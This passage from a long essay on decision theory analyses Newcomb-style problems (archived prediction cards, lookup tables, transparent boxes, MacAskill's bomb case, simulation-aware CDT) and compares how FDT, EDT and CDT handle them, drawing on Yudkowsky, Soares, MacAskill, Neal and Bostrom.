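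One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × r × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − p) × r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The terms containing r are identical, so they cancel. FDT takes one box exactly when p × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means p is above 0.001. (The earlier threshold for an uncertain arrow was about 1 in 980 because it allowed for clerical slips.) If p is 0.01, one-boxing is better by $9,000, whether unrelated entries are nearly always "one box" or hardly ever are.

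The r terms cancel for FDT because it holds unrelated entries fixed when it imagines a different output, but they may not cancel for EDT. Suppose a clerk filled in every entry by guessing from people's passports, without using the procedure, and wrote "one box" for 60% of those who take one box and 40% of those who take both. EDT then expects $600,000 from one-boxing and $401,000 from two-boxing, so it takes one box. FDT takes both, for the same reason that it smokes in the smoking lesion problem. If a fair coin fills in the unrelated entries, r is one half for everyone and the two theories have the same threshold.

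That threshold is the small prize divided by the large one. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, p would have to be above 0.1, which corresponds to the accuracy of 0.55 that Neal gives for such a game. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that in a simulated version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing was the best strategy above an accuracy of 0.55 and two-boxing was the best below it. At 0.5 the predictor guesses at random, and its forecast is independent of the agent's policy.

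### What a track record shows

The agent can estimate p by comparing the table's rows for earlier situations with the choices it made in them. Suppose it starts with odds of one to a million that the table came from its procedure. Each match doubles those odds, because a table from the procedure always matches, while a table filled in by coin flips matches half the time.

| Matches in a row | Odds that the table came from the procedure | p | Expected gain from taking one box instead of both |
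|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | −$999 |
| 9 | 512 to 1,000,000 | 0.00051 | −$488 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1,000,000 | 0.00102 | $23 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 to 1,000,000 | 0.512 | $510,856 |
| 30 | About 1,074 to 1 | 0.999 | $998,070 |

The tenth match changes the decision, although the agent is still about 99.9% sure that the table is random. After twenty matches, it thinks the table is about as likely to be genuine as random.

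If tables from the procedure had no errors, one mismatch would bring p down to zero. If 1% of their entries are wrong, a mismatch divides the odds by 50, and the agent needs about six more matches to make up for it.

The value of r cancels when the agent compares payoffs, but it affects how strong the evidence from each match is. Suppose an unrelated entry has a 90% chance of being "one box", and the agent took one box in every earlier situation. Each match then multiplies the odds by only 1.11, and the agent needs 66 matches in a row instead of ten. A match in a situation where it took both boxes would multiply the odds by ten. If the unrelated table were the founder's sign copied into every row, an agent that had always taken one box would learn nothing from any number of matches.

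### Tables chosen afterwards

A perfect record means much less if somebody chose the table after seeing the agent's choices. Suppose a technician generates random tables until one agrees with all twenty of the agent's past choices, which takes about a million attempts on average. The predictor then uses that table. The table's record is as good as a compiled table's, but its entry for a new situation is still random.

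The doubling rule fails because a table that someone picked for matching twenty choices was certain to match them. Both hypotheses predict the record equally well, so the odds stay at one to a million and the agent should take both boxes.

Counting the tables gives the same answer. Twenty old situations and one new one allow 2,097,152 possible tables, and only two of these agree with the agent on all the old situations. One of the two has "one box" for the new situation and the other has "two boxes", and the agent's record gives no reason to prefer either.

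The entries for the old situations do depend on the agent, since the technician would have kept a different table if the agent had chosen differently. If today's situation exactly repeats one of them, the agent should treat the entry like a preprinted card that somebody filed after a run. A more careful technician might do better than chance in new situations by keeping the simplest rule that fits the record, because the agent's choices may follow that rule.

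The agent can guard against after-the-fact selection by counting only matches that occur after the table is sealed. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* doesn't discuss selected tables, but the randomised trials that Armstrong recommends for supposed predictors would expose most of them. A table that fits only the past would match ten new trials in a row about once in a thousand attempts.

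Neal raises a different worry, that a predictor's track record may not apply to a particular participant. If a predictor predicts 90% of participants correctly, someone with an unusual background may suspect that they belong to the other 10%. That is harder to believe when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time.

### Certain to match, by pure chance

A philosopher can rule out all these doubts by stipulating that the table certainly matches, and by pure chance. Yudkowsky considers a stipulation like this in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, for a table that matches a human brain. In the earlier example of the bin of tables, whatever picked the right table supplied the link.

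An imagined opponent says that a quantum device filled in the table at random. Yudkowsky replies that such a device gives a 1 in some branches of the universe and a 0 in others, so it produces every possible table in some branch, which is equivalent to the bin of all possible tables. The opponent then insists that the right table came out by chance. Yudkowsky answers that the opponent's own specification has now picked out the table, and that our brains fill in what the table would output.

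This explains why the stipulation is easy to imagine, but it doesn't link the entry to the agent. The storyteller is outside the story, and the clerk's coins would have landed the same way whatever the agent's procedure returned. Yudkowsky doesn't suggest otherwise. He concludes that a table generated by pure chance wouldn't be conscious.

A commenter asks whether consciousness can depend on how someone made the table when the result is physically identical. This is a serious objection to a view about consciousness, but not to one about dependence. If the scribe in Paris writes 7336 and a child in Rome happens to scribble the same number, the two notes could be exactly alike, but only the scribe's would have been different if the calculator had displayed something else.

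Telling only stories with a match also makes one-boxing look better than it is. Suppose 200 agents take one box and 200 take both, and a coin flip determines each entry, with heads for exactly half of each group.

| Agents included | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Only the 200 whose entry matched | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The second row leaves out the 100 two-boxers who won $1,001,000 and the 100 one-boxers who won nothing.

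In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski argues that a decision problem should always come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, and that we should judge a theory by how well agents do across that whole process. Here, the process has to include a step that removes the mismatches, and the right choice depends on when that step happens.

- If technicians replace mismatched entries before the agent chooses, they have to work out what it will choose. The final entry then depends on the procedure, and FDT takes one box.
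- If they cancel mismatched rounds after the choice but before paying, the choice affects whether the agent gets paid, so even CDT takes one box.
- If they only leave mismatches out of the published results, the agent should take both boxes.

### Could an agent believe it?

A long track record can't justify believing the stipulation. After sixty matches in a row, the odds would be about a trillion to one that the table came from the procedure. An agent that somehow still knew coins had produced the table would have to give the next entry a 50% chance of matching. Neal doubts that anyone could be absolutely certain a predictor is perfect, and being certain of a perfect coin would be even harder.

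But the agent could have good evidence if someone checked the entry. Suppose a technician tosses a coin to fill in the entry, then runs the agent's procedure on a description that includes the message "the entry matches". The technician sends the message only if the procedure's output agrees with the coin. An agent that receives the message can know that the entry matches and that a coin toss produced it.

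An EDT agent now takes one box, because one-boxing means the box is full. An agent that adds the match to its premises and searches for proofs also takes one box. An FDT agent considers what the procedure's output on this message would affect.

| Output on receiving the message | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Message arrives, $1,000,000 | No message, $1,000 | $500,500 |
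| Both boxes | No message, $1,001,000 | Message arrives, $1,000 | $501,000 |

An agent that gets no message takes both boxes. The output affects when the message arrives but not how often the box is full, so FDT takes both boxes. This is evidence against the view that a known match is enough for dependence.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case from Soares and Fallenstein. A homeowner hears a rumor that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether the rumor is true sends a letter asking for $1,000. The letter comes only if the house is free of termites and the owner will pay, or if it has termites and the owner won't. An EDT agent pays, because paying would then prove that the house is free of termites. An FDT agent refuses, because paying affects whether the letter comes, not whether the house has termites.

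When nobody checks, an agent can't recognize a lucky match before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. An agent that knows a coin flip determined the entry, and gives it a 50% chance of matching, has accurate beliefs and does best by taking both boxes. If the entry turns out to match, it is "two boxes", and the agent gets only $1,000. That result is bad luck and doesn't show that the advice to take both boxes was wrong.

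They also consider an agent that is told it takes $100 instead of $1 only when a cosmic ray has hit its brain, "by pure statistical happenstance". An FDT agent takes the $100 anyway, which proves the statement false. Similarly, if an FDT agent's entry in the table says "one box" and someone promises that its choice will match by luck, the agent would take both boxes and prove the promise false.

Some decision problems may be too confused to test a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend abandoning the smoking lesion problem, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would disappear. *Coherent care* also uses the lesion to argue that a decision problem can be "wrong" in a way that nobody would notice from the moment of choice alone.

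A decision theory may not need to give advice about a lucky match, but the definition of subjunctive dependence should still specify what depends on what, even when the agent can't tell. One reader of *GAZP vs. GLUT* reasonably dismissed a lucky table of a whole human being as too improbable to care about, but a single card filled in by a coin toss matches the agent's choice half the time.

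## When the agent has read the record

In most of the cases so far, the agent chose without knowing what the record contained. Now suppose that a technician takes the card out of the archive and hands it to the agent before the agent chooses. The card reads "one box". It contains no clerical error, and the agent knows that the predictor has filled the opaque box to match.

Reading the card seems to rule out any dependence of its words on the agent's choice. The words will still be there after the agent takes both boxes, so it seems to be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. EDT recommended one box while the agent couldn't see the card, but now recommends both, as CDT does, because an agent that already knows the box is full gets no good news from leaving the $1,000 behind. FDT can still recommend leaving the $1,000.

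### Two clear boxes

FDT's defenders have worked this out for a problem without a card. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher, both boxes are clear. A predictor that is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the small box. The agent then arrives and sees that the large box contains the $1,000,000.

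A CDT or EDT agent adds "the large box is full" to its beliefs and then compares its options. An FDT agent uses the observation only to identify which output it is choosing, since its graph has a separate variable for its output on each input. When it sees a full box, it sets the variable for its output on seeing a full box. The prediction depends on that variable, and what the agent sees depends on the prediction, so the agent doesn't treat the full box as fixed when it compares its options.

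Let q be the probability that the agent would take both boxes if it saw an empty one. The two options are then worth

Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000

Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000

An agent that sees an empty box should take the $1,000, so q should be 1. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when the box is full then has an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for a policy of taking it.

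An agent looking at a million dollars evaluates taking both boxes by imagining that the million probably isn't there. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is odd, but reply that it is no more impossible than the mistaken prediction a CDT agent imagines when it faces a perfect predictor.

People sometimes describe this reasoning as forgetting that the box is full. *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, by a writer who used to describe it that way, rejects the description as shaky. The description also doesn't fit FDT's equation very well, because an FDT agent that really forgot what it saw wouldn't know which variable to set.

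### Should anyone leave the money?

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and EDT agents who knew about the problem in advance would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to perform the act predictably without the binding. They add that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold here.

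Their main argument is that FDT agents end up with more money, because they almost always find the large box full, while agents who would take both boxes almost always find it empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a ride to the city, but only if it will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, just as it gains nothing by leaving $1,000 beside a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the two problems equivalent. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how vivid the desert is, or to the thought of betraying someone who saved their life.

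MacAskill agrees that an agent can benefit from being the sort who leaves the money, but thinks whether leaving it is rational is a separate question. A causal decision theorist can recommend acquiring the disposition and still call the resulting act irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether anyone would want a beloved daughter to follow a theory that left her poorer. MacAskill replies that it depends on what the parent knows. If the predictor is long dead and the parent knows what is in the boxes, the parent should hope the daughter follows CDT and takes both.

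This reply also applies to the ordinary Newcomb problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that a friend who could see into the opaque box would want the agent to take both boxes there too. Someone who takes one box in the ordinary problem is already acting against the advice of every well-informed friend, so leaving the $1,000 when the box is clear is a smaller step than it seems.

In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski rejects separating acts from dispositions. On Demski's view, the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, which should lead to the best acts. Agents using CDT or EDT would often choose to use FDT for later problems, while agents using FDT would choose to keep it. This shows that FDT is more stable than its rivals, but MacAskill could accept that and still deny that stability makes an act rational.

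### The bomb in the left-hand box

Following FDT in the transparent Newcomb problem costs an agent at most $1,000. MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case in which an agent who follows it dies.

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a live bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note explaining that it had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, so it has no reputation to protect.

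CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if the procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would be no bomb.

According to MacAskill, this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he thinks any decision theory should satisfy. It says that an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of each option's payoff should take the option with the highest payoff. MacAskill thinks a similar principle would hold for near-certainty, which matters if nobody should be completely certain of anything. He finds FDT's advice here worse than the worst advice of CDT or EDT. Bentham's Bulldog calls FDT's recommendations in general "extremely implausible on their face".

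The advice depends on the odds. Suppose the agent values its life at L dollars. If it would take Left on reading the note, it loses L in about one in 10^24 cases, whereas if it would take Right, it pays $100 in nearly all of them. Left is better as long as L is less than $10^26, which is far more than all the money in the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same reasoning at lower stakes. In their example, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop a computer program from publishing something that would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the agent will pay. If 0.09% of agents who would refuse get the letter by mistake, refusing costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded, so an FDT agent refuses even after getting the letter. If the error rate were above 0.1%, it would pay.

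*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers MacAskill by counting cases. An agent who would take Left sees the bomb in only one of a trillion trillion cases, and in all the others it keeps both its life and its $100. The essay quotes a commenter, Vaniver, who compares MacAskill's case to pointing at the passengers of a crashed plane. Demski compares it to a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational.

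The passengers and the gambler in these comparisons can't undo their decisions, but the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. FDT's defenders have to explain why the agent should act as if it had no choice, and the low probability of its situation doesn't explain that by itself.

Demski's game-theoretic account of the case is more helpful. One can draw the problem as a tree that starts with the prediction and branches into what the agent might see and do. Taking Left is part of the strategy with the highest expected value over the whole tree, but taking Right is best if the strategy must also be optimal from every point in the tree, however unlikely the agent is to reach it. CDT imposes that extra requirement and FDT doesn't.

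Armstrong also treats the bomb as a game theory problem and compares it to a ransomware attack. The predictor is an extortionist who can encrypt a company's data, and the company can pay $100 or lose the data. Armstrong also assumes that the extortionist ends up worse off after attacking a company that refuses to pay, so it attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company that never pays is almost always left alone, but it suffers badly in the rare case where the extortionist misjudges it. Armstrong sees that loss as a consequence of following a policy that does well in every other case. He doubts that the word "rational" can settle whether to judge the company's choice by that one case, as critics do, or by the whole policy, as defenders do.

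Armstrong also dislikes examples in which one outcome is so much worse than the other. One example is a blackmail case from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, another critic of FDT, in which the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1. People may choose the safe option out of fear when the stakes are this high, which makes it harder to tell what they think about prediction. This is a fair complaint about the bomb as a test of intuition, but it doesn't rebut the objection that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, because FDT does so even when only $1,000 is at stake.

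### What had the earlier run seen?

MacAskill's case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. One commenter on the critique points out that if it saw an empty left-hand box, it would have taken Left, since that was free and safe. The predictor would then have put no bomb in the box, so an agent that sees a real bomb must be facing the predictor's one mistake in a trillion trillion. The agent's choice on seeing a bomb doesn't affect what the simulation did on seeing an empty box. The commenter concludes that even an updateless agent, which FDT closely resembles, should pay the $100.

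The archive has the same ambiguity. Last month, the technicians gave the procedure a description of the boxes. That description couldn't include the text of the card, which they hadn't written yet. Today's agent has the same description plus a card that reads "one box", which is a different input. The card records the procedure's output for the old input, and the agent is choosing the output for the new one.

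The old output constrains the new one only to the extent that the procedure treats the two inputs alike. If the procedure ignores the card, as it might ignore the colour of the box, an agent that takes both boxes today would also have taken both last month, and the card would read "two boxes". If the procedure uses the card, it can return "one box" without a card and "two boxes" with one, and FDT then gives the agent no reason to leave the $1,000.

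### Choosing a policy

This is easier to see if the agent chooses a policy covering every input it might receive, instead of a single action. The three inputs are no card, a card that reads "one box" and a card that reads "two boxes". With two possible actions for each input, there are eight policies. The agent sees only the card that its own policy produced, so the eight policies lead to only four results.

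| Action with no card in view | Action on reading the resulting card | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $0 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The best policy is to take one box when there is no card and both boxes when the card says "one box". An agent choosing a single action has to work out whether last month's output would be different if today's were. An agent choosing a policy sets both outputs, so it only needs to know which inputs its procedure can distinguish. If the procedure can't distinguish these two inputs, the agent must do the same thing in both cases, and taking one box is best.

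The procedure also has to arrive at the same policy both times. It can first work out the best policy from the rules of the problem, then look up the action for the input it has. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares can see, choosing a policy rather than a single action makes a difference only in problems with several agents. For the card, their single-action equation gives the same answer as choosing a policy, as long as the graph has separate variables for the two inputs.

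Choosing a policy usually gives the same result as updating on the evidence, though it may seem to ignore what the agent learns. MacAskill gives the example of someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both kinds and found that they prefer hummus. Avocado is the better choice judged by their earlier beliefs, but they should obviously have hummus. Demski replies that the best policy, even judged by those beliefs, is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Choosing a policy and updating can give different results when, as with the clear boxes, the agent's response to an observation affects whether it makes that observation.

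### Cards that describe their own readers

Suppose the technicians want a card that correctly describes what the agent does after reading it. They can't run the procedure first and write down the result, because the result may depend on what is on the card. They have to write a draft, run the procedure on a description that includes the draft, and check whether the output matches the draft.

Let g(c) be the action that the procedure returns when the card reads c. A correct card must satisfy

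g(c) = c

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of g. With two actions there are only four ways of responding to the card.

| Type of agent | Shown "one box" | Shown "two boxes" | Correct cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | One box | One box | "One box" |
| Always takes both | Both boxes | Both boxes | "Two boxes" |
| Does what the card predicts | One box | Both boxes | Either |
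| Does the opposite | Both boxes | One box | None |

The agent that does the opposite has no fixed point. If the technicians show it "one box", it takes both, and if they show it "two boxes", it takes one. They could still predict its behaviour perfectly and write the prediction on a card, but only if they kept the card out of its sight. (The proof-searching agent that plays chicken with the universe is an agent of this type.)

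An agent that does what the card predicts creates the opposite problem, because either card would be correct. The card's contents therefore depend partly on the agent's procedure, which makes both cards possible, and partly on which draft the technicians try first. The technicians' choice makes a difference of $999,000 to the agent.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor avoids both difficulties by forecasting only what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. An agent might take both boxes if the large one is full, but only the large one if it is empty. The predictor then leaves the large box empty, and the agent takes only that box and gets nothing. The forecast is still correct, because it was about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which it never saw.

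The bomb works as an objection to FDT only if the note is of this self-describing kind. Armstrong points out that a predictor can't simply write an informative note and then simulate the agent reading it, because whether there is a bomb depends on how the simulation turns out. The predictor has to draft the note, simulate an agent who reads it, and leave both the note and the bomb only if that agent takes Right. (Kosoy and Appel's fair counterfactuals would also hold the agent responsible for this trial run, as the run contains no false memories of its own actions.)

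If the predictor were perfect, an agent that takes Left on reading the note could never receive it. This idea gives the title to *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a defence of FDT from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked. By deciding to take Left, the agent makes the combination of a correct note and a bomb impossible. The same reasoning applies to an agent that reads "one box" on a card it knows to be self-describing and correct. If it takes both boxes, the card was wrong, so taking both boxes with a correct card was never one of its options.

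MacAskill's predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, which is enough to make the case possible. If an agent that would take Left finds the note, it has nearly conclusive evidence that the predictor was wrong about it. FDT's defence then depends entirely on judging the policy from before the agent saw the note.

### Which earlier standpoint?

Carlsmith is sympathetic to following the policy one would have wanted to commit to, and doesn't think violating Guaranteed Payoffs is a decisive objection. But he asks which earlier standpoint the agent should judge the policy from. It could go back to just before it saw the boxes, to its childhood, or to a time before it knew anything. Many people now reject beliefs they held as children, and wouldn't want those beliefs to determine how they act today.

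The right standpoint for choosing a policy may also be a state of knowledge the agent was never in. Suppose a stranger asks an agent for $100 and explains that the offer depended on a particular digit of pi. If the digit had been even, the stranger would have given the agent $10,000, provided the stranger had predicted that the agent would pay $100 if the digit was odd. The digit is odd. An agent that knew about the offer but not the digit would give each possibility a 50% chance and expect to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying, while one that knew the digit would refuse. But perhaps this agent learned the digit years before it heard of the offer, so it never knew about the offer without also knowing the digit.

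Even with a standpoint settled, Carlsmith finds it unclear what policy follows. Someone reasoning from before the trip into the desert might commit to paying the driver, while someone reasoning from even earlier might commit to refusing the ride, to discourage their younger self from going into the desert. Most people would reject a commitment to refuse because the agent would die and gain nothing, but a theory that violates Guaranteed Payoffs can't rule it out on that ground alone.

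The worry is less serious when the card came from an ordinary run. The procedure ran last month without a card in view, so a run did occupy the standpoint of not having seen one. If the card describes its own reader, every run of the procedure included a card, and the agent has to judge its policy from a position that no run was in.

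## Could the agent be the replay?

So far we have assumed that the agent in the archive case knows the real boxes are in front of it. But if last month's run was conscious, it had the same evidence as today's agent, because the technicians gave it the same description. An agent that notices this can't be certain that it isn't last month's run, and then even CDT may recommend taking one box.

In the 1980s, Neal wrote a paper on this idea, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He returned to the idea in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). By then, Aaronson and a blogger using the name Count Iblis had each thought of it independently. The argument doesn't use subjunctive dependence. The agent's choice has only ordinary effects, which all come after it, but the agent doesn't know which effects it has.

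*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post, describes a predictor that scans the agent and runs a simulation in which the simulated agent chooses. The predictor then fills the box to match, and the real agent chooses last. No event affects an earlier one. A commenter compares the agent to someone who knows they are descended from a famous person but not whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. Not knowing one's place in a sequence is fairly ordinary, and CDT can handle it.

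### The causal case for one box

Suppose the clerks make no mistakes, and the agent gives a 50% chance to being last month's run and 50% to having the real boxes.

| | The agent is last month's run | The agent has the real boxes |
|---|---|---|
| What the choice affects | The words on the card | Which boxes the agent takes |
| Gain from taking one box instead of both | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |

If the two possibilities are equally likely, the expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, the figure Neal gives for a predictor who simulates the agent. One-boxing is better whenever the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

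An EDT agent expects about twice as much from one-boxing, because it also treats its choice as evidence about what its counterpart does. Neal reconciles the two figures by pointing out that there are two choices, each worth $499,500 and together worth $999,000.

The post applies the same reasoning to a version of the stranger's request for $100 that uses a coin toss instead of a digit of pi and offers a prize of $1,000,000. An agent facing this request might be the stranger's simulation, and its answer might decide whether the real agent gets the prize. A CDT agent that takes this possibility seriously pays the $100.

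The argument depends on the simulated agent caring about the real one, because the million goes to the agent with the real boxes, not to a simulation that ended a month ago. An agent that wouldn't care about that money if it were the simulation would have nothing at stake in that case, so it should choose as though the boxes were real. CDT then recommends taking both boxes again. The post acknowledges that the argument may fail here.

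Neal finds such indifference bizarre and perhaps incoherent. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so anyone who cared only about "me" in so narrow a sense would have no reason to care about their own future. This argument seems to me to overlook that people normally remember being their earlier selves, while today's agent remembers nothing of last month's run. The 2006 paper's simpler solution is to suppose that the agent always meant to give the money to charity, so that the agent in the run and the real agent want the same thing.

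The concern can also be very weak. At equal credence, one-boxing is still better if the agent in the run values each dollar of the real agent's winnings at more than a tenth of a cent. FDT recommends one-boxing even without this concern, because an entirely selfish agent with the real boxes still treats the card as depending on its procedure's output.

The other main assumption is that the run was conscious. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson calls predicting someone's choice in Newcomb's problem "you-complete", meaning that a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of the person. A reader of Aaronson's original post doubted that prediction requires a complete emulation. Neal accepts that if a simulation could be accurate without being conscious, the agent would know it wasn't the simulation, and thinks the agent should then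 take both boxes.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider the bolder possibility that whether an agent should identify with something depends only on how that thing behaves. If so, an agent might treat any prediction that is sure to match its action as a copy of itself, even if nobody ran a simulation. Taken literally, this would allow an agent to wonder whether it is a card, although an agent that is weighing its options has excellent evidence that it isn't one.

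### Looking for the agent in the archive

Nothing deliberates in a log or a lookup table, so the agent can't be in either. It may still be in the run that produced the log or filled in the table. To compile a full table, the technicians ran the procedure on 1,048,576 descriptions. Only one matches what the agent sees now, so the agent can rule out all the other runs.

| What the predictor consults | Where the agent might be, apart from the real boxes | CDT with this uncertainty | FDT |
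|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The run that produced it | One box | One box |
| Replay | The original run, and possibly the replay | One box | One box |
| Re-run | The re-run | One box | One box |
| One-entry table | The run that filled it in | One box | One box |
| Full compiled table | The run that filled in today's row | One box | One box |
| Chance table | Nowhere | Both boxes | Both boxes |

If the counterfactual requirement is right, a replay doesn't run the procedure, so the agent can't be in it. But suppose the agent could be, and gives equal credence to being in the original run, the replay and the real choice. The record fixes how the replay ends, whatever the agent in it is thinking, but the predictor fills the box according to that ending. A CDT agent takes one box either way, because one-boxing gains $666,333 on average if the ending counts as the agent's act, and $333,000 if the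 agent in the replay is treated as powerless.

The two theories agree throughout this table, but for different reasons. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument, an agent influences either the prediction or its own physical choice, whereas in theories like FDT it influences both. This difference matters once the archive changes slightly.

Suppose the agent knows that the opaque box was blue in last month's description and is green today. When it sees a green box, it knows that it isn't last month's run, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT still recommends taking one box if the procedure ignores the colour. Cooper and colleagues mention a similar difficulty for twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear differently coloured shoes. Each can tell which twin she is, although the colour of her shoes doesn't affect how she decides.

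The theories also disagree if the technicians ran the procedure three times and wrote the majority answer on the card. For an FDT agent, all three answers change together, so it takes one box. A CDT agent that might be one of the three runs, and expects the other two to agree, concludes that its own answer won't change the majority. Taking one box then gains nothing in the three runs and loses $1,000 at the real boxes, an average loss of $250 across the four cases, so the CDT agent takes both.

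Neal analyses a version of this case in which every simulated and real agent can randomise. Two of the simulations then sometimes disagree, in which case the third decides the majority. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one box. CDT permits that policy if the agent expects its counterparts to follow it. But by Neal's formula, CDT also permits always taking both boxes if the agent expects its counterparts to do that, which leaves it with $1,000.

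### Replays that change nothing

Those three runs all contributed to the prediction. Suppose instead that one run determined the card, and the technicians later played back a recording of it K times. Suppose also that every replay contains a deliberating agent. The larger K is, the more confident the agent should be that it is in a replay, where its choice affects nothing.

This doesn't change what it should do. With equal credence in each of the K + 2 possibilities, the expected gain from taking one box is

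($1,000,000 − $1,000 + K × $0) / (K + 2) = $999,000 / (K + 2)

This is $499,500 with no replays and about a dollar with a million, but it is never negative. The replays reduce the agent's credence in the original run and in the real choice equally, so K cancels when the agent compares its options. FDT gives the same recommendation because the card still depends on the procedure's output and the replays don't affect the money.

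Cooper and colleagues have a more general result. A predictor that uses some number of simulations could also run one more and ignore it. They prove that adding ignored simulations doesn't change which policies CDT allows, provided that the agent divides its credence in a particular way, known as thirding.

How the agent divides its credence matters when it isn't sure that a run took place. In an example from the same paper, the predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box to match, and on heads it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time overall. The agent might be at the real boxes after heads, at the real boxes after tails, or in the simulation after tails. Thirding gives each of these a probability of 1/3. Halfing keeps heads and tails at 1/2 each and splits the tails half equally, so the simulation gets 1/4. Taking one box comes out ahead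 by $332,667 under thirding and by $249,250 under halfing.

Now add K replays after tails. With thirding, K cancels as before. With halfing, the replays take credence from the simulation and from the real boxes after tails, but not from the real boxes after heads. The expected gain from one-boxing becomes

$499,500 / (K + 2) − $500

This is negative once there are more than 997 replays. A CDT agent that uses halfing would then take both boxes because of recordings that have no effect on the money. That seems a good reason for a CDT agent to use thirding here, or to deny that anyone is in the replays.

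### Does a second playing count?

The calculation treated each replay as another place where the agent might be. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks a related question: if two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, are there two experiences or only one? Bostrom calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication.

One of Bostrom's arguments against Unification is ethical. If Unification is true, copying a brain that is in severe pain adds no pain, so there is no objection to doing it. Worse, if the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably already occurs somewhere, in which case nobody could ever add any pain.

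Another argument is about evidence. Scientists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will mistakenly measure 3.1. The reading of 2.7 is still good evidence, because far more observers get it if the temperature really is 2.7. But under Unification each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so the mistaken readings would be no rarer than the correct ones.

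Unification also makes a person's experience depend on distant events. Someone's brain might stop producing experience at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a series of states that a brain in another galaxy had already gone through.

Zuboff, who imagined the brain with disconnected neurons, defends Unification with another thought experiment. Two identical brains lie at opposite ends of a table, and surgeons swap matching parts until each brain is made entirely of the other's original parts. No single swap moves the person, yet the person ends up at the other end, so Zuboff concludes that they must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two matching streams of experience throughout, regardless of which brain we say ended up at which end.

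In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a contributor who signed as Bruno dismissed Bostrom's argument from ethics in an infinite universe as "wishful thinking". Bruno argued that ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are still rarer than others. A view can be inconvenient for ethics and still be correct, but Bostrom uses the ethical consequences partly to explain what the question means. Bruno's appeal to rare and common histories also seems to bring back some kind of counting.

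Kosoy takes the opposite view from Bostrom for agents that follow infra-Bayesian physicalism. Such an agent cares about which computations the universe runs, so it counts two exact copies as one, except perhaps when both are part of some larger computation. For the same reason, running the same program again on the same input makes no difference to the agent.

Even if Duplication is true, it isn't obvious what makes two runs separate. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise and insulating the halves from each other, until there are two computers running the same program. Adding the insulation doesn't change the signals, but each half could now respond separately if someone gave it a different input. Bostrom thinks this is when the second experience begins.

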